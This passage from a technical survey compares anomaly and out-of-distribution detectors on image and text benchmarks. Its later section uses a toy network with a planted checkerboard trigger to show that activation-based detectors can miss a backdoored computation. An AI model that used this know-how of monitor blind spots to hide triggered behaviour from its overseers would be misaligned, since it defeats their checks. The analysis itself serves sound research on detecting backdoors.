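A small gap suggests that the cut passed through a dense region near the input. The extra factor also eases the range limit, because two inputs in the same leaf can have different scores, and the one further beyond the data tends to score higher. How much this helps depends on the networks. *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* (Le, Manhardt and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 100 hours of driving data, using networks with tanh activations. Tanh keeps every hidden value between −1 and 1, so the outputs and scores still level off for extreme inputs.

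Xu and colleagues tested Deep Isolation Forest on ten tabular datasets, including network traffic and card payments. It averaged an AUROC of 92.5%, compared with 83.6% for the standard forest. The extended forest averaged 88.8% on nine of the datasets and ran out of memory on the tenth, which had 139,352 features. Most of the improvement over the standard forest came from the random networks, since the method still reached 92.0% with the ordinary score.

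Xu and colleagues found that the average AUROC fell when they replaced the random networks with ones trained by Deep SVDD or any of three other methods. They suggest that trained networks are too similar to each other to give the forest the variety it benefits from. An anomaly gets a shorter average path even if it stands out in only some of the 50 representations.

They also compared random and trained features on four datasets of molecules represented as graphs. The standard forest used features from a trained graph network, while Deep Isolation Forest used a network of the same design with random weights. Deep Isolation Forest was the best method on three datasets, but on the fourth its AUROC was 70.1%, compared with 73.3% for the standard forest on trained features.

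An independent comparison on 20 datasets in *OptIForest* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found a much smaller advantage for Deep Isolation Forest over the standard forest. Deep Isolation Forest averaged 79.2%. The paper gives the standard forest's average as 74.3%, but the standard forest's results on the individual datasets average 78.6%. Deep Isolation Forest did better on seven datasets, worse on twelve and the same on one.

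On one dataset of network attacks, both studies found an AUROC of about 92% for Deep Isolation Forest and 73% for the standard forest. On Cover, an ecological dataset, both report about 88% for the standard forest, but Xu and colleagues report 97.2% for Deep Isolation Forest, while Xiang and colleagues report only 76.4%. Deep Isolation Forest's advantage may therefore depend on details of the setup as well as on the data.

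Xiang and colleagues' own method averaged 83.9%. The upper levels of its trees send each point to the nearest of several cluster centres, so these splits depend on distances between points rather than on single coordinates.

### Isolation forests on classifier features

These comparisons mostly used tables of measurements, in which each column has its own meaning. In *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, Garrepalli (2022) tested the standard forest on a classifier's learned features. The task was open-set detection, which means detecting images from classes the classifier was not trained on. For CIFAR-10, Garrepalli trained a 34-layer residual network on six classes and used the other four as anomalies. The CIFAR-100 split was 80 training classes and 20 anomaly classes.

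Garrepalli fitted a separate forest to the penultimate features of each known class and took the lowest score, so an image counted as normal if it fitted any one class. This avoids treating many clusters as one normal group. Even so, the average AUROC over five choices of known classes was only 59.3% on CIFAR-10 and 51.0% on CIFAR-100, close to chance.

The features contained much more information than the forest used. A supervised classifier, trained on labelled examples of known and unknown classes, separated the two groups from the same features with an AUROC of 90.5% on CIFAR-10 and 78.9% on CIFAR-100. It had a large advantage because its training examples came from the same unknown classes as the test images. But the network's largest output before conversion to probabilities, which needs no examples of unknown classes, also reached 77.6% and 71.7%, so even a simple score could use information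 that the forest missed.

The training method made a large difference. Garrepalli also used a triplet loss, which places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. The forest's AUROC on the resulting features rose to 67.9% on CIFAR-10. Garrepalli suggests that it improved because isolation scores are related to the sum of absolute differences between coordinates, and the triplet loss trains the network to make distances meaningful. On the layer just before those features, however, the forest scored 42.8%, worse than chance, while the supervised classifier scored 91.7%.

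Results below chance may arise because unfamiliar images often produce weak activations. If most normal values of a feature are also close to zero, an unfamiliar image falls in the densest part of the range and takes many cuts to isolate. The forest then gives it a low anomaly score, even though its weak activations indicate that it is unfamiliar.

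## Results on out-of-distribution benchmarks

A benchmark score depends on both the features and the detector, and most papers train their own networks, so differences between papers' scores may not come from the detectors alone. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment by running several detectors on features from the same CIFAR-10 network, trained with a supervised contrastive loss. The anomalies came from five datasets: house numbers (SVHN), textures, and three collections of scenes (LSUN, iSUN and Places365).

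| Detector | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| k-th nearest neighbour | 11.07 | 97.93 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 16.52 | 97.15 |
| Principal component analysis | 37.26 | 83.13 |
| Local outlier factor | 40.06 | 93.47 |
| One-class SVM | 52.27 | 65.16 |
| Isolation forest | 65.49 | 76.98 |

Nearest-neighbour distance was best on both measures, AUROC and the share of anomalies missed at the 95% threshold, and only the Mahalanobis distance came close. The order of the other detectors depended on the measure. The one-class SVM missed fewer anomalies than the isolation forest, but its AUROC was almost 12 points lower.

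The SVM did poorly because it ranks about half of the anomalies, on average, as more normal than a typical normal image. At the 95% threshold, it flags about 48% of the anomalies. Each of these outscores at least 95% of the normal images, so together they contribute 45 to 48 points of the AUROC. The other 52% contribute only 17 to 20 points, so on average they outscore just 33% to 38% of the normal images.

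### How much tuning could explain

The paper's appendix suggests a reason. The SVM had $\nu=0.5$ and a Gaussian kernel with $\gamma=1/512$, which is far too wide if the SVM received the same unit-length vectors as the nearest-neighbour detector. Two vectors at right angles have a squared distance of 2, so their kernel value is $e^{-2/512}=0.996$, almost the same as the value of 1 for identical vectors. A kernel this wide ranks inputs by their distance from a single central point. Contrastive training puts the ten classes in separate directions, so this point lies in the empty space between them. An anomaly between the classes can therefore be closer to it than the normal images are.

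A much narrower kernel would probably close most of the gap, because the SVM would then behave like a nearest-neighbour detector. Sun and colleagues used a validation procedure to choose $k$ for their own detector from ten values, but they list only one setting for each of the other detectors. The SVM's result is therefore better evidence about that kernel width than about one-class SVMs in general.

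Tuning would probably help the isolation forest less. It used common settings, with 100 trees each built on 256 images, and more trees would still spread their cuts thinly over the 512 features. The local outlier factor used 50 neighbours, like the nearest-neighbour detector, but a different number might have suited it better.

### The effect of the training method

On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way to one trained contrastively. Their baselines included the softmax score, which treats an image as anomalous if the network's highest class probability is low. The table gives FPR95 for each set of anomalies.

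| Anomalies | Softmax score, ordinary training | Nearest neighbours, ordinary training | Nearest neighbours, contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (species) | 55.0 | 59.8 | 30.2 |
| SUN (scenes) | 70.8 | 68.9 | 49.0 |
| Places (scenes) | 74.0 | 78.2 | 59.2 |
| Textures | 68.0 | 10.9 | 15.6 |
| **Average** | **67.0** | **54.7** | **38.5** |

With ordinary training, the nearest-neighbour detector's lead comes entirely from Textures. On the other three datasets, it misses 68.9% of the anomalies on average, slightly more than the softmax score's 66.6%. Contrastive training lowers the detector's FPR95 by 19 to 30 percentage points on those three datasets but raises it by about 5 points on Textures.

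The network also affects which dataset is easy. On a vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour detector missed only 7.3% of the iNaturalist images but 39.9% of the textures.

The contrastive loss may not account for all of the improvement. The contrastive ImageNet network was also more accurate than the ordinary one (79.1% compared with 75.1%). On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues trained the contrastive network for 500 passes through the data and the ordinary one for only 100.

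*Mahalanobis++* reports a similar result that higher accuracy cannot explain, because its contrastive ResNet-50 was less accurate than the ordinary one (78.7% compared with 80.9%). Averaged over five sets of anomalies, contrastive training still lowered FPR95 from 67.8% to 47.0% for nearest neighbours and from 72.0% to 54.0% for the softmax score. But a training method that improves the features for one detector can make them much worse for another. For the Mahalanobis distance on unscaled features, FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 95.5%, which is no better than random scores, while on scaled features it fell from 52.0% to 44.5%.

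### OpenOOD v1.5

Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison used only far-OOD anomalies. When they used CIFAR-100's object photographs, which are near-OOD, instead, FPR95 for nearest neighbours on their contrastive network rose from 11.1% to 38.8%. The main comparison in OpenOOD v1.5 covers both kinds of anomaly and includes nearest neighbours, but not one-class SVMs, Deep SVDD or isolation forests.

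Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times on CIFAR-10 and three times on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For the full ImageNet, they used an existing ResNet-50. The table gives near-OOD AUROC followed by far-OOD AUROC. The networks in the first three rows were trained in the ordinary way. CIDER combines contrastive training with nearest-neighbour scoring.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
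|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64 / 92.96 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
| Softmax score | 88.03 / 90.73 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.20 / 89.72 | 61.93 / 74.72 | 55.44 / 74.25 |
| CIDER | 90.71 / 94.71 | 80.58 / 90.66 | 68.97 / 92.18 |

On near-OOD images, which resemble the training data, the nearest-neighbour detector beats the softmax score by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 but trails it by 1.8 points on ImageNet-200 and 4.9 points on the full ImageNet. On far-OOD images, it keeps its lead, which grows from 2.2 to 5.0 points.

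CIDER's results also show that contrastive training does not always help a nearest-neighbour detector. On far-OOD images, CIDER scores about 2 points higher than nearest neighbours on an ordinary network, for both CIFAR-10 and the full ImageNet. On near-OOD images, it gains almost nothing for CIFAR-10 and loses about 2 points for the full ImageNet. For ImageNet-200, it is worse on both near-OOD and far-OOD images.

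Zhang and colleagues found no method that was best on every benchmark. ASH, which alters a network's activations before computing a score from its outputs, did best on the full ImageNet, with 78.17% on near-OOD images and 95.74% on far-OOD images. However, it was more than 15 points behind nearest neighbours on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10. On the CIFAR benchmarks, special training methods did better than detectors added to an ordinary network. For example, a network that also learned to predict how an image had been rotated reached 92.68% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10. Special training methods generally did not do better on ImageNet.

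### Why the lead disappears on near-OOD images

Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of an overall winner partly to inconsistent evaluation in earlier papers. That cannot explain why nearest-neighbour detectors do worse than the softmax score within a single benchmark. They more likely do worse because a network with 1,000 classes has many groups of similar classes, so an unfamiliar object often falls between two known ones. Its distance to its neighbours may then be no larger than a familiar object's, while the network's output is split between the two classes.

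Suppose two breeds of dog have 1,000 reference images each, with feature vectors on a circle. The first breed's vectors are spread evenly from −5 to 5 degrees and the second's from 15 to 25 degrees. The network's logit for each breed is 50 times the cosine of the angle between the image's feature vector and the breed's centre, and softmax turns the two logits into probabilities. The detector uses $k=1{,}000$, as Sun and colleagues did on ImageNet.

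| Image | Angle | Distance to the 1,000th neighbour | Highest class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First breed, typical | 0° | 0.09 | 95% |
| First breed, at the edge | 5° | 0.17 | 82% |
| Unknown breed | 10° | 0.17 | 50% |
| Unrelated pattern | −30° | 0.60 | over 99.99% |

The nearest-neighbour detector cannot separate the unknown breed from a normal image at the edge of its class, because both get the same distance. The softmax score correctly ranks the unknown breed as the most anomalous of the four. The nearest-neighbour detector catches the unrelated pattern, which is far from all the reference images. The softmax score misses it, because the pattern is so much further from the second breed than from the first that the network gives the first a probability close to 1. A smaller $k$ would help with the unknown breed here, but only because the example leaves a clean gap between the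 breeds.

One of the modern networks in *Mahalanobis++*, a Swin transformer, shows the same pattern. On the near-OOD set SSB-hard, which contains 980 categories from a larger version of ImageNet, nearest neighbours missed 82.3% of the anomalies and the softmax score missed 63.8%. On NINCO, a smaller near-OOD set assembled by hand, nearest neighbours missed 57.2% and the softmax score missed 48.2%. Nearest neighbours missed fewer anomalies than the softmax score on all three far-OOD sets, for example 6.8% compared with 21.1% on iNaturalist. However, on ConvNeXt V2, a network of another design, nearest neighbours were slightly better than the softmax score on both near-OOD sets.

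The choice of $k$ may also contribute. Zhang and colleagues tuned each method on a small set of validation anomalies, except the softmax score, which has no setting to tune. For CIFAR-10, these anomalies came from Tiny ImageNet, which also supplies near-OOD test images. For ImageNet, they came from the same source as one of the far-OOD sets, so the tuning may have favoured a value of $k$ that suits far-OOD images.

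### Newer networks

OpenOOD v1.5 tested methods published up to 2023, mostly on ResNets. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) compares detectors on 44 ImageNet networks, including large transformers pretrained on much larger image datasets. It averages FPR95 over OpenOOD's two near-OOD and three far-OOD datasets.

| Detector | Average FPR95 over 44 networks (%) |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, scaled features | 34.9 |
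| Mahalanobis distance, unscaled features | 42.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9 |
| Softmax score | 52.7 |

Nearest neighbours had a lower FPR95 than the softmax score on 35 of the 44 networks. Five of the nine exceptions were vision transformers trained with the same data augmentation and regularisation. The Mahalanobis distance on scaled features beat nearest neighbours on all 44.

This result seems to contradict Sun and colleagues, who found nearest neighbours far better than the Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet. With ordinary training, the disagreement may arise because they used the standard Mahalanobis distance, which does not scale the features. With contrastive training, the two studies are harder to reconcile. Sun and colleagues' Mahalanobis baseline was SSD+, which does scale the features, yet its FPR95 was 63.2%, compared with 38.5% for nearest neighbours. On a contrastive ResNet-50,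 *Mahalanobis++* reports an FPR95 of 44.5% for the scaled Mahalanobis distance and 47.0% for nearest neighbours. The two studies used different anomalies, but it is unclear whether that accounts for the difference.

The choice of network often matters more than the choice of detector. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, nearest neighbours missed 76.6% of anomalies using features from a ResNet-18, but 26.5% using features from a vision transformer pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset. Switching to the scaled Mahalanobis distance lowered these miss rates by 3.7 and 7.6 percentage points.

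Pretraining on ImageNet-21k also helped networks whose normal data were the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It lowered FPR95 for nearest neighbours from 53.4% to 31.2% on a ConvNeXt V2 network and from 66.1% to 40.2% on a DeiT III transformer. But the anomalies in SSB-hard come from ImageNet-21k, so these networks had probably learned to recognise many of the categories that count as unknown. In that case, the benchmark measures whether a detector can find objects outside the classifier's labels even when the network learned their categories in pretraining.

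Four of the 44 networks started as CLIP or SigLIP, general-purpose image models that learn to match images with captions. These networks also do well. Nearest neighbours missed between 28.7% and 35.6% of anomalies on them. The advantage over the softmax score was 16.8 points on the SigLIP network but less than 2 points on the two larger CLIP networks.

Zhang and colleagues also tested CLIP and DINOv2, but only with scores based on the networks' outputs. DINOv2 beat an ordinary ImageNet classifier of similar size in every comparison. CLIP was much better on far-OOD images but gave mixed results on near-OOD ones.

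### Text embeddings

None of these image comparisons includes Deep SVDD. Xiao and Fan (2025), in *Text-ADBench*, compared all four detectors on text. They built 12 datasets from collections such as news articles, film reviews, emails and Wikipedia entries, treating one or more categories as normal and others as anomalous. They turned each text into a vector (an embedding) in 33 ways. Most of these used a large language model adapted to produce embeddings, and the rest used older models or OpenAI's embedding services. The table gives the average AUROC over the 12 datasets.

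| Detector | With the best embedding for each dataset | Averaged over all embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 90.7 | 77.7 |
| One-class SVM | 89.7 | 74.7 |
| Autoencoder | 89.5 | 78.9 |
| Local outlier factor | 88.2 | 78.3 |
| Deep SVDD | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Isolation forest | 80.5 | 68.0 |

Xiao and Fan conclude that nearest neighbours do best overall, based on each detector's highest of 33 test scores on each dataset. Picking the highest score requires labelled anomalies. When scores are averaged over all embeddings, the autoencoder and the local outlier factor are slightly ahead. Deep SVDD and the isolation forest do worse than nearest neighbours and the one-class SVM on both measures. The SVM does much better here than in Sun and colleagues' comparison, which supports the view that its poor result there was partly due to its settings.

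Training also affects detection on text. Xiao and Fan compared versions of the same language models with and without contrastive training on labelled pairs of texts. With each text's embedding taken from its final token, contrastive training raised the average AUROC over ten detectors and all 12 datasets from 60.7% to 80.8% for LLaMA-2. The gain was only 3 to 4 points for LLaMA-3 and Mistral, which started from higher scores.

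The detectors found differences in subject much more easily than differences in opinion. Averaged over all embeddings, nearest neighbours scored between 84% and 95% on the five datasets of Wikipedia entries, where the anomalies described a different kind of thing. It averaged only 56.8% when positive IMDB film reviews were normal and negative ones were anomalous. Positive and negative reviews of the same film share most of their subject matter, so their embeddings may be close together.

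Despite the low score, a language model can recognise a negative review, even when the review's sentiment hardly affects the distances between the model's embeddings. In a smaller experiment, Xiao and Fan showed Mistral 100 normal texts and asked it to score new ones. It reached 73.1% on the IMDB reviews and 82.1% on a dataset of single sentences from reviews, while nearest neighbours on embeddings from a version of Mistral scored only 54.7% and 53.7%. Over all 12 datasets, however, the embeddings did far better, averaging 79.2% compared with 55.9% for the prompts.

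### Better embeddings, worse detectors

In *NLP-ADBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on eight text datasets, using embeddings from BERT (768 features) and a newer OpenAI model (3,072 features). They fitted each detector only to normal text, with its default settings. They included the local outlier factor and LUNAR, a neural network that learns to score inputs from the distances to their neighbours, but not one-class SVMs or plain nearest-neighbour distance. The table gives the average AUROC over the eight datasets.

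| Detector | BERT | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| LUNAR | 68.8 | 86.3 |
| Local outlier factor | 68.9 | 82.0 |
| Isolation forest | 56.1 | 54.7 |
| Deep SVDD | 56.0 | 51.6 |

The newer embedding improved the two nearest-neighbour methods by 13 and 18 points, so it contains more useful information. Deep SVDD and the isolation forest did slightly worse with it, scoring close to chance. Both declines fit known weaknesses of the methods, since the forest has four times as many features to split on and the Deep SVDD loss does not reward keeping the extra information.

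Three of the isolation forest's eight results with the OpenAI embedding match, to four digits, the results of other detectors with BERT on the same datasets, which suggests copying errors. The other five average 50.1%, so the conclusion does not depend on these three.

Default settings may have lowered Deep SVDD's scores in particular. Xiao and Fan found much higher scores with some embeddings, including 99% on several of the Wikipedia datasets. The normal class in each of those datasets is a single kind of entry, which should be easy to gather around one point.

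### When the anomalies are in the reference set

The benchmarks described so far give the detectors only normal examples. *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead leaves anomalies in the data, at about 3% to 5% of the texts, and tests how well each detector finds them. In practice, a reference set that nobody has checked could also contain anomalies. The benchmark uses eight embeddings and default settings, and does not include Deep SVDD.

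Nearest-neighbour distance performed badly on a collection of text messages with 144 spam messages among 4,969. With OpenAI's largest embedding, its AUROC was 17.0%, so it ranked a spam message as more normal than an ordinary message about 83% of the time. Cao and colleagues found that spam messages form compact clusters, so the nearest neighbours of a spam message are other spam messages, and its distance is small unless $k$ is larger than the cluster.

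The isolation forest was less affected and scored 53.0% with the same embedding. With an older OpenAI embedding, it reached 73.8%, compared with 32.1% for nearest neighbours. Its random subsampling probably helps, because a sample of 256 messages contains only about seven spam messages on average.

A few anomalies in the reference set may even help an isolation forest. When Li and colleagues fitted one only to normal messages from a similar collection of text messages, using the same large OpenAI embedding, its AUROC was just 37.5%. This fits Sternby and colleagues' argument that isolation forests are poorly suited to purely normal training data. The two studies prepared their data differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

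Cao and colleagues rank nearest neighbours among the best detectors despite the failure on spam, because the method did well on most of the other datasets. But the one-class SVM has a higher average AUROC than nearest neighbours with all three OpenAI embeddings, for example 71.2% compared with 67.8% with the oldest. Average ranks don't show how badly a detector fails, which may matter more to someone who can deploy only one.

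No detector did well on hate speech or offensive language. Nearest neighbours had the best AUROC on both, with 64.2% on hate speech and 55.9% on offensive language. Whether a message is offensive often depends on who wrote it and in what context, and the embedding of a single message contains little of that information.

### Assumptions and results side by side

The table lists each detector's main assumption, one case where it did well and one where it did badly. Numbers are AUROC unless marked otherwise.

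| Detector | Main assumption | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-th nearest neighbour | Normal inputs have close neighbours in the reference set and anomalies do not | Far-OOD images on a contrastive CIFAR-10 network: 97.9% (Sun and colleagues) | Text messages with similar spam left in the reference set: 17.0% (Cao and colleagues) |
| One-class SVM | One kernel width suits all the normal data | Text with the best embedding for each dataset: 89.7% (Xiao and Fan) | Ten separate image classes with what was probably too wide a kernel: 65.2% (Sun and colleagues) |
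| Deep SVDD | Training can gather normal inputs around one point while anomalies stay away | News articles from one broadcaster as normal data: 91.6% (Hofmann and colleagues) | Eight text datasets with an OpenAI embedding: 51.6% (Li and colleagues) |
| Isolation forest | A few cuts on single features can separate anomalies | Text with the best embedding for each dataset: 80.5% (Xiao and Fan) | Unknown CIFAR-100 classes: 51.0% (Garrepalli) |
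| Mahalanobis distance, for comparison | Each class forms a Gaussian cloud of the same shape | 44 ImageNet networks with scaled features: average FPR95 of 34.9% (*Mahalanobis++*) | A contrastive ResNet-50 with unscaled features: FPR95 of 95.5% (*Mahalanobis++*) |

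## Whether an anomaly score on activations can identify a new computation

Good performance on an out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmark does not show whether a detector also responds to unusual steps inside the network. We can partly answer this by reasoning alone, because these detectors usually score a single vector of activations.

### Equal activations get equal scores

Let $h(x)$ be the activations at the monitored layer for an input $x$. Once someone has fitted a detector to a reference set, its score is a fixed function $s$ of that vector, so

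$$h(x)=h(x')\quad\Rightarrow\quad s(h(x))=s(h(x')).$$

Suppose a network labels one image "airplane" because of the wings and another because of a planted checkerboard, and both images produce the same activation vector at the penultimate layer. Any detector at that layer then gives the two images the same score, whatever its $k$, kernel width or number of trees.

The score also does not depend on any computation after the monitored layer. A detector on an early layer would give the same scores if someone replaced all the later weights, even if the replacement turned a harmless feature into a trigger. In language models, detectors often score the activations at a single token, but later layers also use activations from other tokens. Two prompts can therefore have the same activations at the monitored token and still lead to different outputs.

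Reducing the vector to one number loses more information. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2025) proves that if different inputs can share a score, some other input distributions produce exactly the same distribution of scores as the normal one. A test based only on the score flags inputs from those distributions no more often than it flags normal inputs. The theorem does not show that backdoored images come from such a distribution.

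In their experiments with CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance and several other scores separated each kind of anomaly from normal images. But the scores for mirrored photographs, butterflies and handwritten digits overlapped heavily, so a score is little help in identifying what caused an alarm.

### A network with three early features

A very small network is enough to show how all four detectors can fail. Its early layer computes three features of a photograph. Feature $a$ is 1 if the picture contains wings, $b$ is 1 if it contains a planted checkerboard, and $c$ is 1 if the background is snow. The output is 1 for "airplane" and 0 for anything else:

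$$y=\min(1,\,a+b).$$

The network does not use $c$. The reference set contains a truck on a road, with features $(0,0,0)$, and an airplane in a clear sky, with features $(1,0,0)$.

The network labels two new photographs "airplane". One shows a truck with the checkerboard, $(0,1,0)$, and the other shows an airplane over snow, $(1,0,1)$. The network labels the airplane correctly because of its wings, as usual, but mislabels the truck because of the checkerboard, which did not affect any reference output. A detector of novel computations should flag only the truck.

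In the early layer, the truck is at distance 1 from the reference truck and $\sqrt2$ from the reference airplane. The airplane over snow is at distance 1 from the reference airplane and $\sqrt2$ from the reference truck. Their nearest-neighbour distances are therefore equal, whether $k$ is 1 or 2. At the output, both have the value 1, the same as the reference airplane.

The one-class SVM gives each reference point a weight of one half, so both photographs get the score

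$$\rho-\tfrac12\left(e^{-\gamma}+e^{-2\gamma}\right),$$

whatever the kernel width. An isolation forest never cuts on $b$ or $c$, because neither varies in the reference set. Each tree makes a single cut on $a$, and both photographs have a path length of 1, as do the reference points.

| Detector | Truck with checkerboard, early layer | Airplane over snow, early layer | Either photograph, output |
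|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, $k=1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One-class SVM, $\gamma=1$ | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Isolation forest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Deep SVDD fails for a different reason. During training, the distance loss changes each first-layer weight in proportion to the feature it multiplies. Since $b$ and $c$ are zero in every reference example, the loss never changes their weights. Weight decay shrinks these weights to zero. The truck with the checkerboard then gets the same score as the reference truck, and the airplane over snow gets the same score as the reference airplane. Without weight decay, the weights keep their random starting values, so the scores depend partly on those values.

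The ties come from the numbers chosen, but other numbers can give a worse ranking. If snow produces an activation of 2 instead of 1, the harmless airplane is at distance 2 and gets a higher anomaly score than the truck.

Scaling the vectors to length one does not reliably help either. The reference truck's vector is all zeros and cannot be scaled, so suppose every vector has a fourth feature that always equals 1. After scaling, the truck with the checkerboard is 0.77 from its nearest reference vector and the airplane over snow is 0.61 from its own, so the truck correctly ranks as more anomalous. With a snow activation of 2, the airplane's distance rises to 0.92 and it wrongly ranks above the truck again.

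No score computed from the early layer alone can fix this in general. A second network could have the same early layer but the output $\min(1,a+c)$. It would agree with the original network on both reference photographs, but snow would make a truck count as an airplane and the checkerboard would have no effect. A detector should therefore flag the truck with the checkerboard, $(0,1,0)$, in the original network and the truck in snow, $(0,0,1)$, in the second. A detector that uses only the early activations gives each truck the same score in both networks, so it cannot rank the trucks correctly in both.

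The missing information is in the later weights. The outgoing weight is 1 for $a$ and $b$ and 0 for $c$. Multiplying each early activation by its outgoing weight gives its contribution to the output before the cap at 1. The contributions are $(0,1,0)$ for the truck with the checkerboard and $(1,0,0)$ for the airplane over snow. The reference contributions are $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,0,0)$, so the nearest-neighbour distance is now 1 for the truck and 0 for the airplane. An isolation forest would still miss the truck, because the contribution of $b$ never varies in the reference set.

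### Do real computations leave traces?

The example proves that these detectors can fail even when the early features are perfectly clean and the detectors work as designed, but it does not show how often this happens in real networks. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of features, and a planted trigger may change many of them, while a new background may change few.

Another argument for activation-based detectors is that a network's activations across all layers record the whole computation, so two inputs that go through different steps must have different activations somewhere. In the example, the checkerboard truck is at distance 1 from the reference set in the early layer, so a detector on that layer with a threshold below 1 would catch it.

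The same threshold would also flag the airplane over snow. A detector can use a trace to flag something new, but not to determine whether it affected the output. If unfamiliar backgrounds are much more common than triggers, most of the detector's alarms will be false.

A better-chosen layer might avoid these false alarms. If a middle layer has dropped $c$ but still keeps $a$ and $b$ apart, the airplane over snow is at distance 0 and the checkerboard truck at distance 1, so nearest neighbours get both right. Such layers may be common, because trained classifiers discard much of what is irrelevant to their labels. Finding one is harder without an example of the trigger, since the layer must come after the network drops the snow but before it merges the wings and the checkerboard.

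A detector can also separate the truck from the airplane by joining the early features and the output into one vector $(a,b,c,y)$. The truck's distance is then $\sqrt2$ and the airplane's is 1. In the reference set, $y$ always equals $a$, and the trigger breaks that pattern. Taking the highest score from any layer would not separate the photographs, because they are tied at both layers. The joint vector's advantage disappears if the snow activation is 2, because the airplane's distance is then 2, which is larger than the truck's.

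Only experiments can therefore show how often anomaly scores distinguish a new computation from harmless novelty. Tests on models with a planted second behaviour measure this directly. Research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection provides indirect evidence because it studies the opposite case, where the input is new but the computation may well be familiar.

### Known classes in unfamiliar images

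Three variants of ImageNet show known classes in new ways. ImageNet-C adds blur, noise and other corruptions, ImageNet-R contains drawings and images in other styles, and ImageNet-V2 contains newly collected photographs.

Zhang and colleagues added these images to the normal test data and left the anomalies unchanged, a setting known as full-spectrum detection. Most of the detectors they tested on ImageNet lost more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC. The softmax score's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, which trains the classifier to sort images into broad groups before choosing a class, lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%. Far-OOD detection also got worse, and the softmax score's AUROC fell from 85.2% to 72.3%.

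ASH had the best near-OOD result on the ordinary ImageNet benchmark, but its full-spectrum AUROC on a ResNet-50 was only 43.0%, averaged over three near-OOD datasets in *AdaSCALE* (2025). Altered images of known classes thus tended to look more anomalous than images of unknown classes. On a RegNet, a different convolutional network, ASH reached 57.9%.

Some of the alarms on altered images were justified. Flagging a drawing of a dog, for example, is useful if the classifier would mislabel it. When Zhang and colleagues counted the variants as normal images, the classifier's accuracy on normal images fell from 76.18% to 54.35%. The lower figure averages ordinary and altered images, so accuracy on the altered ones alone must have been lower still.

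Training a classifier with AugMix, which blends altered copies of each image, can reduce the problem. AugMix raised the full-spectrum near-OOD AUROC of SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class, from 61.2% to 69.7%. The softmax score's AUROC rose by only 2.4 points. AugMix may make the features of altered images more like those of the originals, which would help a detector that compares features directly.

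### Nearest neighbours on ImageNet-OOD

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built ImageNet-OOD, a set of anomalies that look like ordinary ImageNet photographs, to separate the effects of new classes from those of new appearance. They took images from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, which was collected in the same way, and removed every class that overlapped with the 1,000 known ones. They also removed classes that people cannot reliably tell apart, such as violas and violins. The final set has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

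They then scored these images with nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks, using either ordinary or altered ImageNet images as the known classes. For new-class detection, they counted only the ImageNet-OOD images as anomalies. For failure detection, they also counted images of known classes that the classifier got wrong. The table gives the average AUROC for nearest neighbours and the softmax score.

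| Images of known classes | New classes: nearest neighbours | New classes: softmax | Failures: nearest neighbours | Failures: softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 59.3 | 79.8 | 55.0 | 86.9 |
| ImageNet-C (corruptions) | 39.7 | 55.5 | 51.9 | 80.8 |
| ImageNet-R (styles) | 36.9 | 48.0 | 52.7 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) | 26.3 | 46.4 | 47.2 | 76.8 |

Nearest neighbours did worst on sketches. An image of an unknown class had a higher anomaly score than a sketch of a known class only 26% of the time.

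The classifier's mistakes do not explain this result. If nearest-neighbour distance were high mainly for sketches the network misclassifies, it would detect failures well, but its AUROC in the failure columns is close to 50% in all four rows. On these networks, distance from the reference set barely predicts whether the network's answer is right.

The softmax score has an advantage at failure detection because it is based on the network's estimate of how likely its label is. The comparison may also understate how well nearest-neighbour detectors can perform, since they often do much better on networks trained with a contrastive loss or pretrained on more data.

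Three further tests suggest that detectors respond strongly to appearance. In one, Yang and colleagues used a separately trained network to measure how far each image was from its closest match in ImageNet. Among images at similar distances, detectors flagged the restyled images of ImageNet-R more reliably than the unknown objects in ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues confirmed this statistically for three detectors, including ViM, which combines the network's outputs with a measure of unusual features.

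They also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, which lowered the classifier's confidence that it was an ostrich from almost 100% to 98%. ViM scored the original photograph as more normal than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but the zoomed version as more normal than only 61.6% of them. One image proves little, but in this case the anomaly score changed greatly while the network's answer hardly changed.

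The last test used five networks with random weights, so the detectors had no learned classes to rely on. Seven detectors still tended to rate heavily blurred images as anomalous and noisy ones as normal, while their detection of ImageNet-OOD images was close to chance. A score can therefore respond to blur or noise without indicating anything about a computation the network has learned.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) found a smaller effect of appearance. It sorted ImageNet-21K images by how far they differ from ImageNet in meaning and in appearance, then tested detectors on a ResNet-50. Detection worked best when the anomalies differed a lot in meaning and little in appearance, but AUROC changed only slightly with appearance. The results may disagree because this experiment varied the appearance of the anomalies, which all came from ImageNet-21K, while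 full-spectrum tests vary the appearance of the normal images and include blur and sketches.

### What an OOD detector ought to flag

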